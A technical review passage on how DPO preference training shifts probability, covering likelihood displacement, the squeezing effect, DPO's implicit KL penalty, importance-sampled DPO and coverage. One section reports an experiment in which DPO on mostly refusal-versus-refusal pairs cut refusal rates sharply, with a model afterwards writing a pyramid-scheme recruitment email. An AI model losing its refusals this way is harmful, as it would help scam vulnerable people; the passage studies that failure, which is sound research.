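Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

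If $H^+=(2,0)$ and $H^-=(3,1)$, the score is $6-4=2$. If $H^-$ is $(0,2)$ instead, the score is $0-4=-4$. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score simplifies an exact expression for how fast the chosen response's log-probability changes. In that expression, each inner product has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues set all of these coefficients to one, although only about 69% were positive in the models they checked.

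The simplified score still predicted well how training would change the likelihood of chosen responses. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each subset. The higher the subset's score, the more the chosen responses fell in likelihood, without exception. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely.

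Ranking the pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. This doesn't refute the argument in *Smaug*, because even the closest UltraFeedback pairs are probably much less alike than two solutions that differ by one digit. The two responses in each pair usually come from different models and differ throughout.

The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different UltraFeedback responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore divided out the response lengths when they used the score to filter data.

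### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement did more lasting harm when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and two models that already refused most of them. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred one. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

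One epoch of DPO cut the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. When asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused in both of its original responses but wrote the email after DPO.

Most of the pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Pairs of the same type did have higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives:

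| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell |
| DPO with a supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on responses labelled by people | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |

Filtering (last row) raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss did, even though the chosen refusals still became far less likely. The lost probability must have gone mostly to other refusals. A fall in the chosen responses' log-probability therefore does not show whether a model has become less safe.

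The experiment probably exaggerates both the problem and the benefit of filtering. The researchers used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in their one-token runs. The filtered dataset also contained fewer than 20 pairs, so the models trained on it received much less training. That could explain why their refusals did not collapse, though not why they increased. Results were similar when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

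### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also come from the rejected response alone. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which most of the probability moves to the most likely response when training lowers the probability of a response that is already very unlikely.

The effect follows from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of token D by gradient descent changes the logits as follows, where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_i$ the current probability of token $i$:

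$$z_D \to z_D - \eta\,(1-p_D), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad (i\neq D)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to the token's current probability. With four tokens and a deliberately large step of $\eta=2$, the probabilities change like this:

| Token | Start | First change in logit | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +1.20 | 75% | 90% |
| B | 30% | +0.60 | 21% | 8% |
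| C | 9% | +0.18 | 4% | 1% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | −1.98 | 0.05% | 0.002% |

A gained 30 percentage points, but D had only one to lose, so the rest came from B and C, even though nothing in the data marks them as dispreferred. A token's log-probability falls when its own logit falls or when other logits rise, and raising the logit of the most likely token has the largest effect.

This does not happen when the rejected token is likely to begin with. One step against A instead of D lowers A's probability from 60% to 29% and raises those of the other three tokens.

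The example does not by itself explain displacement in DPO. If the chosen response had token B at this position, the DPO update would raise B's logit by $\eta$, lower D's by $\eta$ and leave the others unchanged, so B could not lose probability. But once the two responses differ, the remaining tokens of the rejected one follow text that does not occur in the chosen one, so only the downward push acts at those positions. Because the network shares its parameters across positions, the resulting shift towards the likeliest token can carry over to similar positions in the chosen response.

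In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small model, with DPO on HH dialogues for several epochs. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 nats and that of rejected responses fell by 26.4, so the gap between them widened by 14.5. The log-probability of unrelated responses also fell, by 27.6 nats, while that of the model's likeliest output rose by 5.9.

Long training on little data has a similar effect. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 on 100 HH pairs for up to 1,000 epochs. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell while the gap between them widened. In a larger run with 1,000 pairs, they also summed the weight each pair had received in the gradient. The top tenth of the pairs accounted for about 11% of the total early on and 40 to 44% after 1,000 epochs.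 By then most pairs had large margins and contributed little to the gradient, so much of it came from a few difficult pairs.

In *3D-Properties* (2025), Yan, Miao and colleagues reproduced displacement in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely as probability moved to the two unseen responses. The effect was mild when chosen and rejected responses all started at 12% probability, and stronger in other settings where some started at 2%. This fits the squeezing effect, since a rejected response that starts likely takes longer to become very unlikely.

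Their explanation, that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses, is less convincing because the DPO gradient always gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weight. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of $\pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit. But training adjusts the network's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability, which cancels the factor.

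### When a fall is expected

Chosen responses can also become less likely when training is working. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, the average log-ratio of these responses is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy lowers this average, whether or not the change improves it.

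The reference model never imitates the chosen responses perfectly, so training can make them somewhat more likely. If $p_w$ is the true distribution of chosen responses, their average log-ratio is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_w\|\pi)$. This can be positive, but it can't exceed the first term, which is the reference's error in imitating the chosen responses.

In the refusal experiment, the model generated both responses in each pair, so the chosen ones were somewhat better than its average response. Even then, perfect training can make them less likely. Suppose that rewards under the reference are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen response is always the better of two samples. Its average reward is then 0.56 above the mean. Under the optimal RLHF policy, its average log-ratio is

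$$\frac{0.56}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta^2}$$

This is +0.06 nats at $\beta=1$, −0.9 nats at $\beta=0.5$ and −44 nats at $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy shifts probability to responses much better than the winner of a typical pair. The last figure is unrealistic because it assumes the model can find responses ten standard deviations above its average. But it shows that even a very large fall does not by itself mean training has failed.

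Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates on TL;DR against the average log-ratio of the chosen summaries. As the log-ratio fell, win rates first rose and then declined. They found the same pattern when they plotted win rates against KL divergence, so the log-ratio of chosen responses seems to be mainly another measure of drift.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a small number of outlier tokens accounts for much of the change in a response's likelihood. If one token in a 100-token answer falls from 10% to 0.001%, that token alone lowers the answer's log-probability by 9.2 nats, although the model may still write the same answer with one word replaced. The paper suggests that this is why DPO can improve generated text while making the chosen responses less likely.

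Displacement is harmless when the responses that gain probability are as good as those that lose it. Researchers can check this from the model's probabilities if answers are one token long, but for longer answers they have to sample from the trained model and judge the outputs. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. Displacement was dangerous in the refusal experiment because most pairs contained two responses of the same kind and the main alternative to refusing was to comply.

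### Changing the penalty or the gradient

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to keep chosen responses from becoming less likely. Pipano and colleagues start from the KL penalty. Let $t=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The KL divergence is the average of $t\log t$ over responses sampled from the reference model. The minimum of $t\log t$ is at $t=1/e$, about 0.37, not at $t=1$. This does no harm when the average covers all responses, because one response can only lose probability if others gain it.

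They also prove that a version of the RLHF objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. Under this version, the optimal policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. DPO training doesn't have to end up at this policy, since the ordinary objective leads to the same loss.

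As a remedy, they replace $t\log t$ with a function whose minimum is at $t=1$ or above. Their choice, $(\log t)^2/2$, is not convex, which earlier work on such penalties had required. In the resulting loss, called SquaredPO, the implicit reward changes from $\beta\log t$ to $\beta(\log t)/t$:

| $t$ | Implicit reward in DPO | Implicit reward in SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $-2.3\beta$ | $-23\beta$ |
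| 0.5 | $-0.69\beta$ | $-1.4\beta$ |
| 2.7 | $1.0\beta$ | $0.37\beta$ |
| 10 | $2.3\beta$ | $0.23\beta$ |

The loss now rises much more when a chosen response loses probability. A much smaller drop in a rejected response's probability is also enough to produce a large margin, so the pair's gradient shrinks sooner. The reward peaks at $t=e$, so raising a chosen response's probability beyond about 2.7 times its value under the reference never lowers the loss. Pipano and colleagues report that SquaredPO reduced displacement on TL;DR and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

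Mouiche and Bahi target the squeezing effect more directly. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the response becomes unlikely:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at $s=0.2$, 0.5 at $s=0.1$ and 0.08 at $s=0.05$. Training treats the gate as a constant at each step, so the policy cannot lower the loss by changing it.

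The gate also strengthens the push on the chosen response. For a pair with log-ratios of 1 (chosen) and −30 (rejected) at $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives a margin of 3.1 and a weight of 0.04. With $g=0.05$, the margin falls to 0.25 and the weight rises to 0.44. The upward push on the chosen response becomes about ten times as strong, while the downward push on the rejected one is halved.

In Pythia-410M, gating turned the 11.9-nat fall of chosen responses into a rise of 1.2 to 1.3 nats. Mouiche and Bahi compared it with several existing methods:

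| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 to +8.9 | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.4 to −3.9 |

Ren and Sutherland proposed extended fine-tuning, which trains the model on both chosen and rejected responses before DPO so that the rejected ones start out more likely. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiments, this did not stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely. DPO-Shift, which weakens the push on all rejected responses together, also made little difference. Cal-DPO, which ties implicit rewards to fixed targets, did almost as well as gating. IPO, which gives the margin a finite target, also removed most of the drop, which suggests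 that limiting the margin matters more than how it is limited. Mouiche and Bahi also report that judges preferred the responses of gated models, but their most detailed measurements come from a very small model trained on 5,000 pairs.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term to the loss that keeps the total length-adjusted probability of the chosen and rejected responses steady. With this term, the likelihood of chosen responses stayed roughly the same throughout DPO training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose by more than 20% in relative terms, and results on general benchmarks by more than 9%. These gains are better evidence of a benefit than the steadier likelihoods, because the benchmarks test the model's actual output.

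The same pattern appears in models that take images as input. In *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of chosen responses rose briefly under DPO, then fell markedly after step 1,000. An asymmetric version of the loss, which acts mostly on the rejected responses, kept the chosen reward comparatively steady and slightly widened the gap between chosen and rejected rewards.

Filtering by CHES score leaves the loss unchanged but discards every comparison between similar responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComPO, a method meant to keep the information in those comparisons. ComPO uses an ordinary preference loss for pairs that the reference model clearly separates. For the others, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change raises the chosen response's likelihood and lowers the rejected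 one's, and combines the results into an update. A change that lowers both likelihoods therefore doesn't count as an improvement. ComPO improved on existing direct alignment methods with models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, including in win rates adjusted for length.

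## DPO's implicit penalty weakens away from the reference: the importance-sampling experiment

When both responses in a pair lose probability to responses outside the data, a penalty on drift should resist that shift. DPO has no separate penalty, but part of its loss acts like one near the reference policy. This effect weakens as the policy moves away, because the loss measures the policy only on responses in the data. Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct this by weighting each preference pair by how likely the current policy is to produce its two responses.

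### The penalty inside the loss

Write $u(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response and $h=u(y_w)-u(y_l)$ for the log-ratio gap of a pair, so that the margin is $\beta h$. The small-margin expansion of the DPO loss given earlier is one case of a formula that Tang and colleagues derive for any loss of the form $\mathbb{E}[g(\beta h)]$:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\beta h)] \approx g(0) + g'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h] + \frac{g''(0)}{2}\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$$

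As before, the term in $h$ rewards wider gaps and the term in $h^2$ acts as the penalty.

The expansion is exact for IPO because its loss is quadratic. Near the reference, DPO behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$, since the ratio of $g''(0)$ to $|g'(0)|$ is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO. SLiC has no such penalty near the reference because its loss is linear until the margin reaches 1, so the squared term is zero.

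DPO should therefore need a larger $\beta$ than IPO to keep the model equally close to the reference. Tang and colleagues tested this on summaries, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge and values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Squared losses such as IPO's did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most other losses at about 10. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the peaks had similar heights and KL divergences. The shape of the loss changed the best $\beta$ but had little effect on the quality achievable at a given KL divergence.

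### Where the responses come from

All these losses average the penalty over the same stored responses. To see why that matters, suppose that both responses in a pair are independent samples from some distribution $\mu$. Treating the samples as fixed, the gradient of half the squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\nabla\tfrac12 h^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[u\,\nabla\log\pi] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[u]\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla\log\pi]$$

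If $\mu$ is the current policy, the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. The product on the right then disappears. What remains is twice the gradient of the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla\tfrac12 h^2\big] = 2\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Tang and colleagues print this without the factor of 2, because their derivation contains a stray ½. The direction of the gradient is the same either way, but with the correct factor DPO matches the RLHF objective. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and rewards and margins are small, a DPO step on fresh samples follows

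$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

So the KL penalty has its intended strength as long as the responses come from the current policy. In offline training, this is true at the first step if the reference model generated the responses, because the policy still equals the reference. It stops being true as the policy changes while the responses stay fixed.

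### How the penalty misses a large drift

There is a simple formula for the size of the penalty. When the two responses are independent samples, half the mean squared gap equals the variance of the log-ratio:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[h^2] = \mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(u)$$

Take the earlier response B, whose probability is one in a million under the reference and 50% after training, and let all other responses shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats. The log-ratio of B is 13.1, and that of every other response is −0.69. The penalty depends on who wrote the responses:

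| Source of the responses | Half the mean squared gap | Downward pull on B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 47.7 | 6.9 |
| Reference policy | 0.00019 | 0.000028 |

The pull is 250,000 times too weak on reference samples because B hardly ever appears in them. Only the gradients match in the top row, so its value of 47.7 is not the KL divergence either.

A real dataset would do even worse, because it would almost certainly contain no evidence that the policy had moved. With two reference samples for this prompt, the chance that either one is B is about two in a million. Any other two responses have the same log-ratio, so their gap is zero.

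### A common fall in log-ratios

Nguyen and colleagues explain the failure differently. When the reference wrote the responses, the average log-ratio is minus the forward KL divergence, and the gradient of the penalty becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[u\,\nabla\log\pi] + 2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\nabla\log\pi]$$

They point out that the KL divergence in the second term is positive, so a step against that term lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. They conclude that the penalty itself moves probability to responses outside the reference distribution, and does so more strongly as the policy drifts.

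This reading fails in a simple case. Suppose every response in the dataset has a log-ratio of −5. All gaps are zero, so the penalty and its gradient must be zero too. In the formula, with averages taken over the dataset, the first term is −10 times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ and the second is +10 times the same average, so they cancel.

Together the two terms equal $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(u-\bar u)\,\nabla\log\pi]$, where $\bar u$ is the average log-ratio. The penalty pushes down responses with an above-average log-ratio and pushes up those below average, but it does nothing to stop a fall in log-ratio that all of them share. That fall must come mainly from the part of the loss that widens the gaps, acting through shared parameters.

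The penalty can still push an individual response the wrong way, as one of Nguyen and colleagues' own examples shows. It has four possible responses with rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. We can compute the two penalties at the optimal policy for $\beta=0.1$, assuming that each response has its own logit:

| Reward | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio | Effect of the KL penalty | Effect of the penalty on reference samples |
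|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.3% | −2.7 | up | down |
| 1 | 10% | 96.7% | 2.3 | down | down |
| 0 | 10% | 0.004% | −7.7 | up | up |
| 0 | 30% | 0.013% | −7.7 | up | up |

The top response has a log-ratio of −2.7, which means it has lost most of its probability, and a true KL penalty would restore some of it. The offline penalty instead pushes the response down further, because −2.7 is above the average log-ratio on reference samples, which is −4.2.

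Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy towards this optimum at values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 and measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two penalties. The similarity was high at large $\beta$, dropped quickly as $\beta$ shrank and could become negative. At the exact optimum, the calculated similarity is 0.91 for $\beta=1$ and −0.04 for $\beta=0.1$.

### The two penalties in a language model

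Tang and colleagues tracked the squared gap and the KL divergence while training a 700-million-parameter model on summaries. With a large $\beta$, the squared gap stayed small and the KL divergence rose and fell with it, but with a small $\beta$, the squared gap grew quickly and the two were much less closely related. This agrees with the calculations, since the two penalties should match only near the reference.

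They also report that the KL divergence varied by an order of magnitude more than the squared gap, even where the two were well correlated. The ranges they give do not support this. The KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared gap from about 0.03 to 3.2, a factor of about 100 in both cases.

In a separate toy example, the reference is a mixture of three bell curves and the policy is the same mixture shifted sideways by an adjustable distance. The penalty, averaged over a third distribution, has several local minima, some at shifts far from zero. Gradient descent on this penalty could therefore leave the policy far from the reference. Tang and colleagues needed at most five random attempts to find such a case. They add that training always starts at the reference, where the penalty works best, so the poor minima may matter less in practice.

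### Weighting pairs by the current policy

One remedy is to sample new responses during training, which costs time and requires someone or something to label them. Nguyen and colleagues instead use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. If the reference produces a response 1% of the time and the policy 5% of the time, each stored copy should count five times. For a pair, the two ratios multiply:

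$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} = e^{\,u(y_w)+u(y_l)}$$

Importance-sampled DPO (IS-DPO) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight $w$. The weight has to act as a constant in each update, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by making both responses unlikely.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss of DPO trained on fresh samples if the reference model generated the stored responses and both policies can produce the same set of responses. Under these conditions, the weighted penalty has the same gradient as the true KL divergence. Their theorem also omits the factor of 2. In the four-response example, the weighted penalty's gradient stayed closely aligned with that of the KL divergence at every $\beta$.

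The weights vary enormously because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens. If both responses in a pair have a log-ratio of 10, the weight is about 500 million, and the pair would dominate its batch. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight at a value $\epsilon$. The cap makes the estimate less accurate on average but much more stable.

The paper's printed formula is $\max(w,\epsilon)$, a floor that would raise every weight below $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and leave larger weights unchanged. The intended formula must be $\min(w,\epsilon)$, because the abstract describes clipping to a maximum value and the discussion of $\epsilon$ treats larger values as permitting larger updates. The best setting found was $\log\epsilon=1$, a cap of about 2.7, which gave a win rate of about 92% on summaries and the highest KL divergence of the caps tried. According to the paper, if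 the cap were too high, a few pairs with very large weights would dominate training.

### Why it acts like early stopping

The importance weight distinguishes the two outcomes compared earlier, where the log-ratios were 1 and −1 in one case and −3 and −5 in the other. At $\beta=0.1$, ordinary DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.45 in both cases. The importance weight is 1 in the first case and $e^{-8}$, or 0.0003, in the second, so the pair has almost no further influence once both responses have become unlikely.

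During training, the average ratio of policy to reference probability on the stored responses fell steadily. Updates therefore relied on fewer and fewer pairs, until the policy nearly stopped moving. The printed floor would prevent this by keeping every weight at or above $\epsilon$.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect to the weighted loss giving no updates for responses that the reference cannot produce. Strictly speaking, this rarely applies, because a language model gives almost every response some probability. The practical limit is that the dataset contains almost none of the responses the policy now prefers, and weighting can only change the influence of responses already in it.

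Vanishing weights stop a drifted policy where it is, but they don't pull it back towards the reference as a true KL penalty would. They also remove the upward push on chosen responses that have become unlikely, so those responses have little chance to recover.

The cap weakens the correction further. In the example with response B, any pair of B and a different response should have a weight of about 250,000, so a cap of 2.7 leaves the pull on B about 90,000 times too weak. The stopping effect is therefore a more plausible reason for the method's results than an accurate estimate of the KL divergence.

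### Results on summaries

Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO in the TL;DR experiment described earlier, at $\beta=0.01$, $0.05$ and $0.1$. The gold reward model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that matched 75.2% of held-out preference labels. It compared two summaries for each of 512 posts with the dataset's summaries.

At $\beta=0.01$, every existing method except $\chi$PO peaked early and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level through the second epoch, at a much lower KL divergence. Averaged over three random seeds, IS-DPO had the highest win rate at each $\beta$.

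IS-DPO's drift levelled off at $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}\approx5.5$, a KL of about 30 nats, without any need to evaluate responses along the way. A developer could get a similar benefit by stopping ordinary DPO near its peak, but would have to sample and judge responses during training to find that peak.

At $\beta=0.1$ the order of drift reversed, and IS-DPO drifted further than the other methods but still had a better win rate. The importance weights seem to make the final drift less dependent on $\beta$, and IS-DPO is therefore not simply DPO with a stronger restraint.

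The figure of 30 nats depends on how the researchers estimated KL divergence. The usual estimator averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi - 1$ over the policy's samples. The paper prints the last two terms as $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1$, with the ratio inverted. This is probably a misprint, since the inverted ratio would become extremely large for a policy that drifted far. If the code contained the same error, an estimate of 30 would mean the true KL divergence was at most about 3.3 nats.

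### Results on dialogue and instructions

The other experiments used one epoch at $\beta=0.05$. They include the earlier HH comparison with two judges. They also test how well policies trained on UltraFeedback follow instructions, using AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures a win rate against a strong model's answers, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10.

| Method | HH, reward model | HH, GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
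|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | **6.85%** | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | **84.6%** | **74.0%** | 6.33% | **5.44** |

IS-DPO led on three of the four measures and beat DPO on all four. $\chi$PO did best on AlpacaEval 2.0 but worst on MT-Bench. No other method beat DPO on more than one measure.

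IS-DPO's margins over DPO are small. On the HH dialogues, it gained about three percentage points with either judge. The results varied by less than one point between random seeds, but the GPT judge scored only 256 prompts. With that few prompts, a win rate near 72% has a standard error of about 2.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and a standard error of about 0.8 points at these win rates, so the differences between DPO, IS-DPO and $\chi$PO on that test could be due to chance. The paper labels its second judge GPT-4, but according to the appendix, GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, did all the judging.

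Using one $\beta$ for every method may also have favoured some of them, because Tang and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ can differ tenfold between losses. A fairer test would tune $\beta$ for each method and compare the best results. The summary experiment, which covers three values of $\beta$ and follows each run over time, is better evidence that IS-DPO prevents the late decline. Nguyen and colleagues did not test models larger than 3 billion parameters.

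### Other weights and unknown data sources

The importance weight is correct only if the reference model wrote the stored responses. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback and the HH dialogues, so the correct weight would divide by each response's probability under the model that produced it, which developers often cannot compute. The weights still shrink when both responses become unlikely, so the early-stopping effect can still occur, but the theorem no longer applies.

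Barla and colleagues avoid the problem without needing to know who wrote the data. Their method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), trains several policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines them by a worst-case rule, which favours responses that the policies agree on. They prove guarantees for the tabular case, in which every response has its own parameter.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which also gives more influence to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weights are not a valid correction for the change in policy, but reports that, in its experiments, WPO consistently improved on DPO. This supports giving less influence to pairs the policy has moved away from, though not the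 specific weights of IS-DPO.

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of preference training for speech models, notes that WPO changes how much each pair counts but keeps DPO's dependence on the margin. IS-DPO does too. The loss on a pair with a substantial weight can still decrease while both responses become less likely, and the weight limits this drop in likelihood only after much of it has happened.

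## A four-response example: sparse data and the weakness of the KL penalty

Importance weighting is meant to restore the KL penalty that DPO loses as the policy drifts. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty would be too weak even if training applied it perfectly. They illustrate this with a prompt that has four possible responses and a preference dataset too small to cover them all. We can compute the optimal policies for DPO and their alternative, $\chi$PO, by hand.

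### Ten comparisons

The reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time and a worthless filler response 40% of the time. It gives two rare responses, one good and one bad, 5% of the time each. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for the good one and 0 for the other two. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses.

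The data consist of ten pairs of responses sampled from the reference. The chance that none of these 20 responses is rare is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. In that case both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. DPO's optimal policy then multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$:

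| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 74.2 | 6.3% |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.004% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 1,101.3 | 93.7% |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.03% |

The average true reward falls from 0.30 under the reference to 0.032 under DPO. The KL divergence is mostly due to the safe and bad responses:

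$$0.063\,\log\frac{0.063}{0.5} + 0.937\,\log\frac{0.937}{0.05} \approx -0.13 + 2.74 = 2.61 \text{ nats}$$

A drift of 2.6 nats would not look alarming in practice, since IS-DPO's drift in the summary experiments levelled off at about 30 nats without a decline in quality. Even a policy that always gave the bad response would be only $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, from the reference.

The safe and filler responses, the only ones in the data, both became less likely. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers see the same thing in language models, where the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fall. Here it happens because the learner has to choose between two reward functions that both assign a definite reward to responses absent from the data.

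### The coverage coefficient

A better warning sign is the coverage coefficient, the average ratio of policy to reference probability over the policy's own responses:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It equals 1 for the reference and is larger for any other policy. For the DPO policy it is $0.063^2/0.5 + 0.937^2/0.05$, about 17.5. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows only slowly as a large ratio becomes more extreme.

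The coverage coefficient limits how much worse the reward model can become when the policy moves. Let $e(y)$ be the learned reward minus the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

Preference data constrain the last factor, the mean squared error on reference samples. These data determine only differences in reward, so Huang and colleagues state the bound for the difference between a response and one drawn from the reference. In the example, the error is $-1$ on the good response, $+1$ on the bad one and zero elsewhere, which makes the mean squared error 0.1. The average error is therefore at most 0.32 under the reference (the actual value is 0.10) and at most 1.32 under the DPO policy (the actual value is 0.94).

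No comparable bound holds for KL divergence. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one, which it overrates by 1, and the reference gives that response one time in a million. The root-mean-square error on reference samples is 0.001. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time, with the others shrinking in proportion, has an average error of 0.1, which is a hundred times larger. Yet its KL divergence is only 1.06 nats. Its coverage coefficient is about 10,000, and the square root of that matches the hundredfold increase in error.

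### Coverage of one policy or of all

Ten comparisons can show a learner that the safe response beats the filler, but they contain nothing about the good response, so it can't learn to choose that one. A policy that always gives the safe response has a coverage coefficient of 2 and earns a reward of 0.5, far more than DPO's 0.032. Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimization comes from missing information or from algorithms that use the available information badly. In this example, missing information explains why no learner can reliably earn 1, but not why DPO does worse than the reference.

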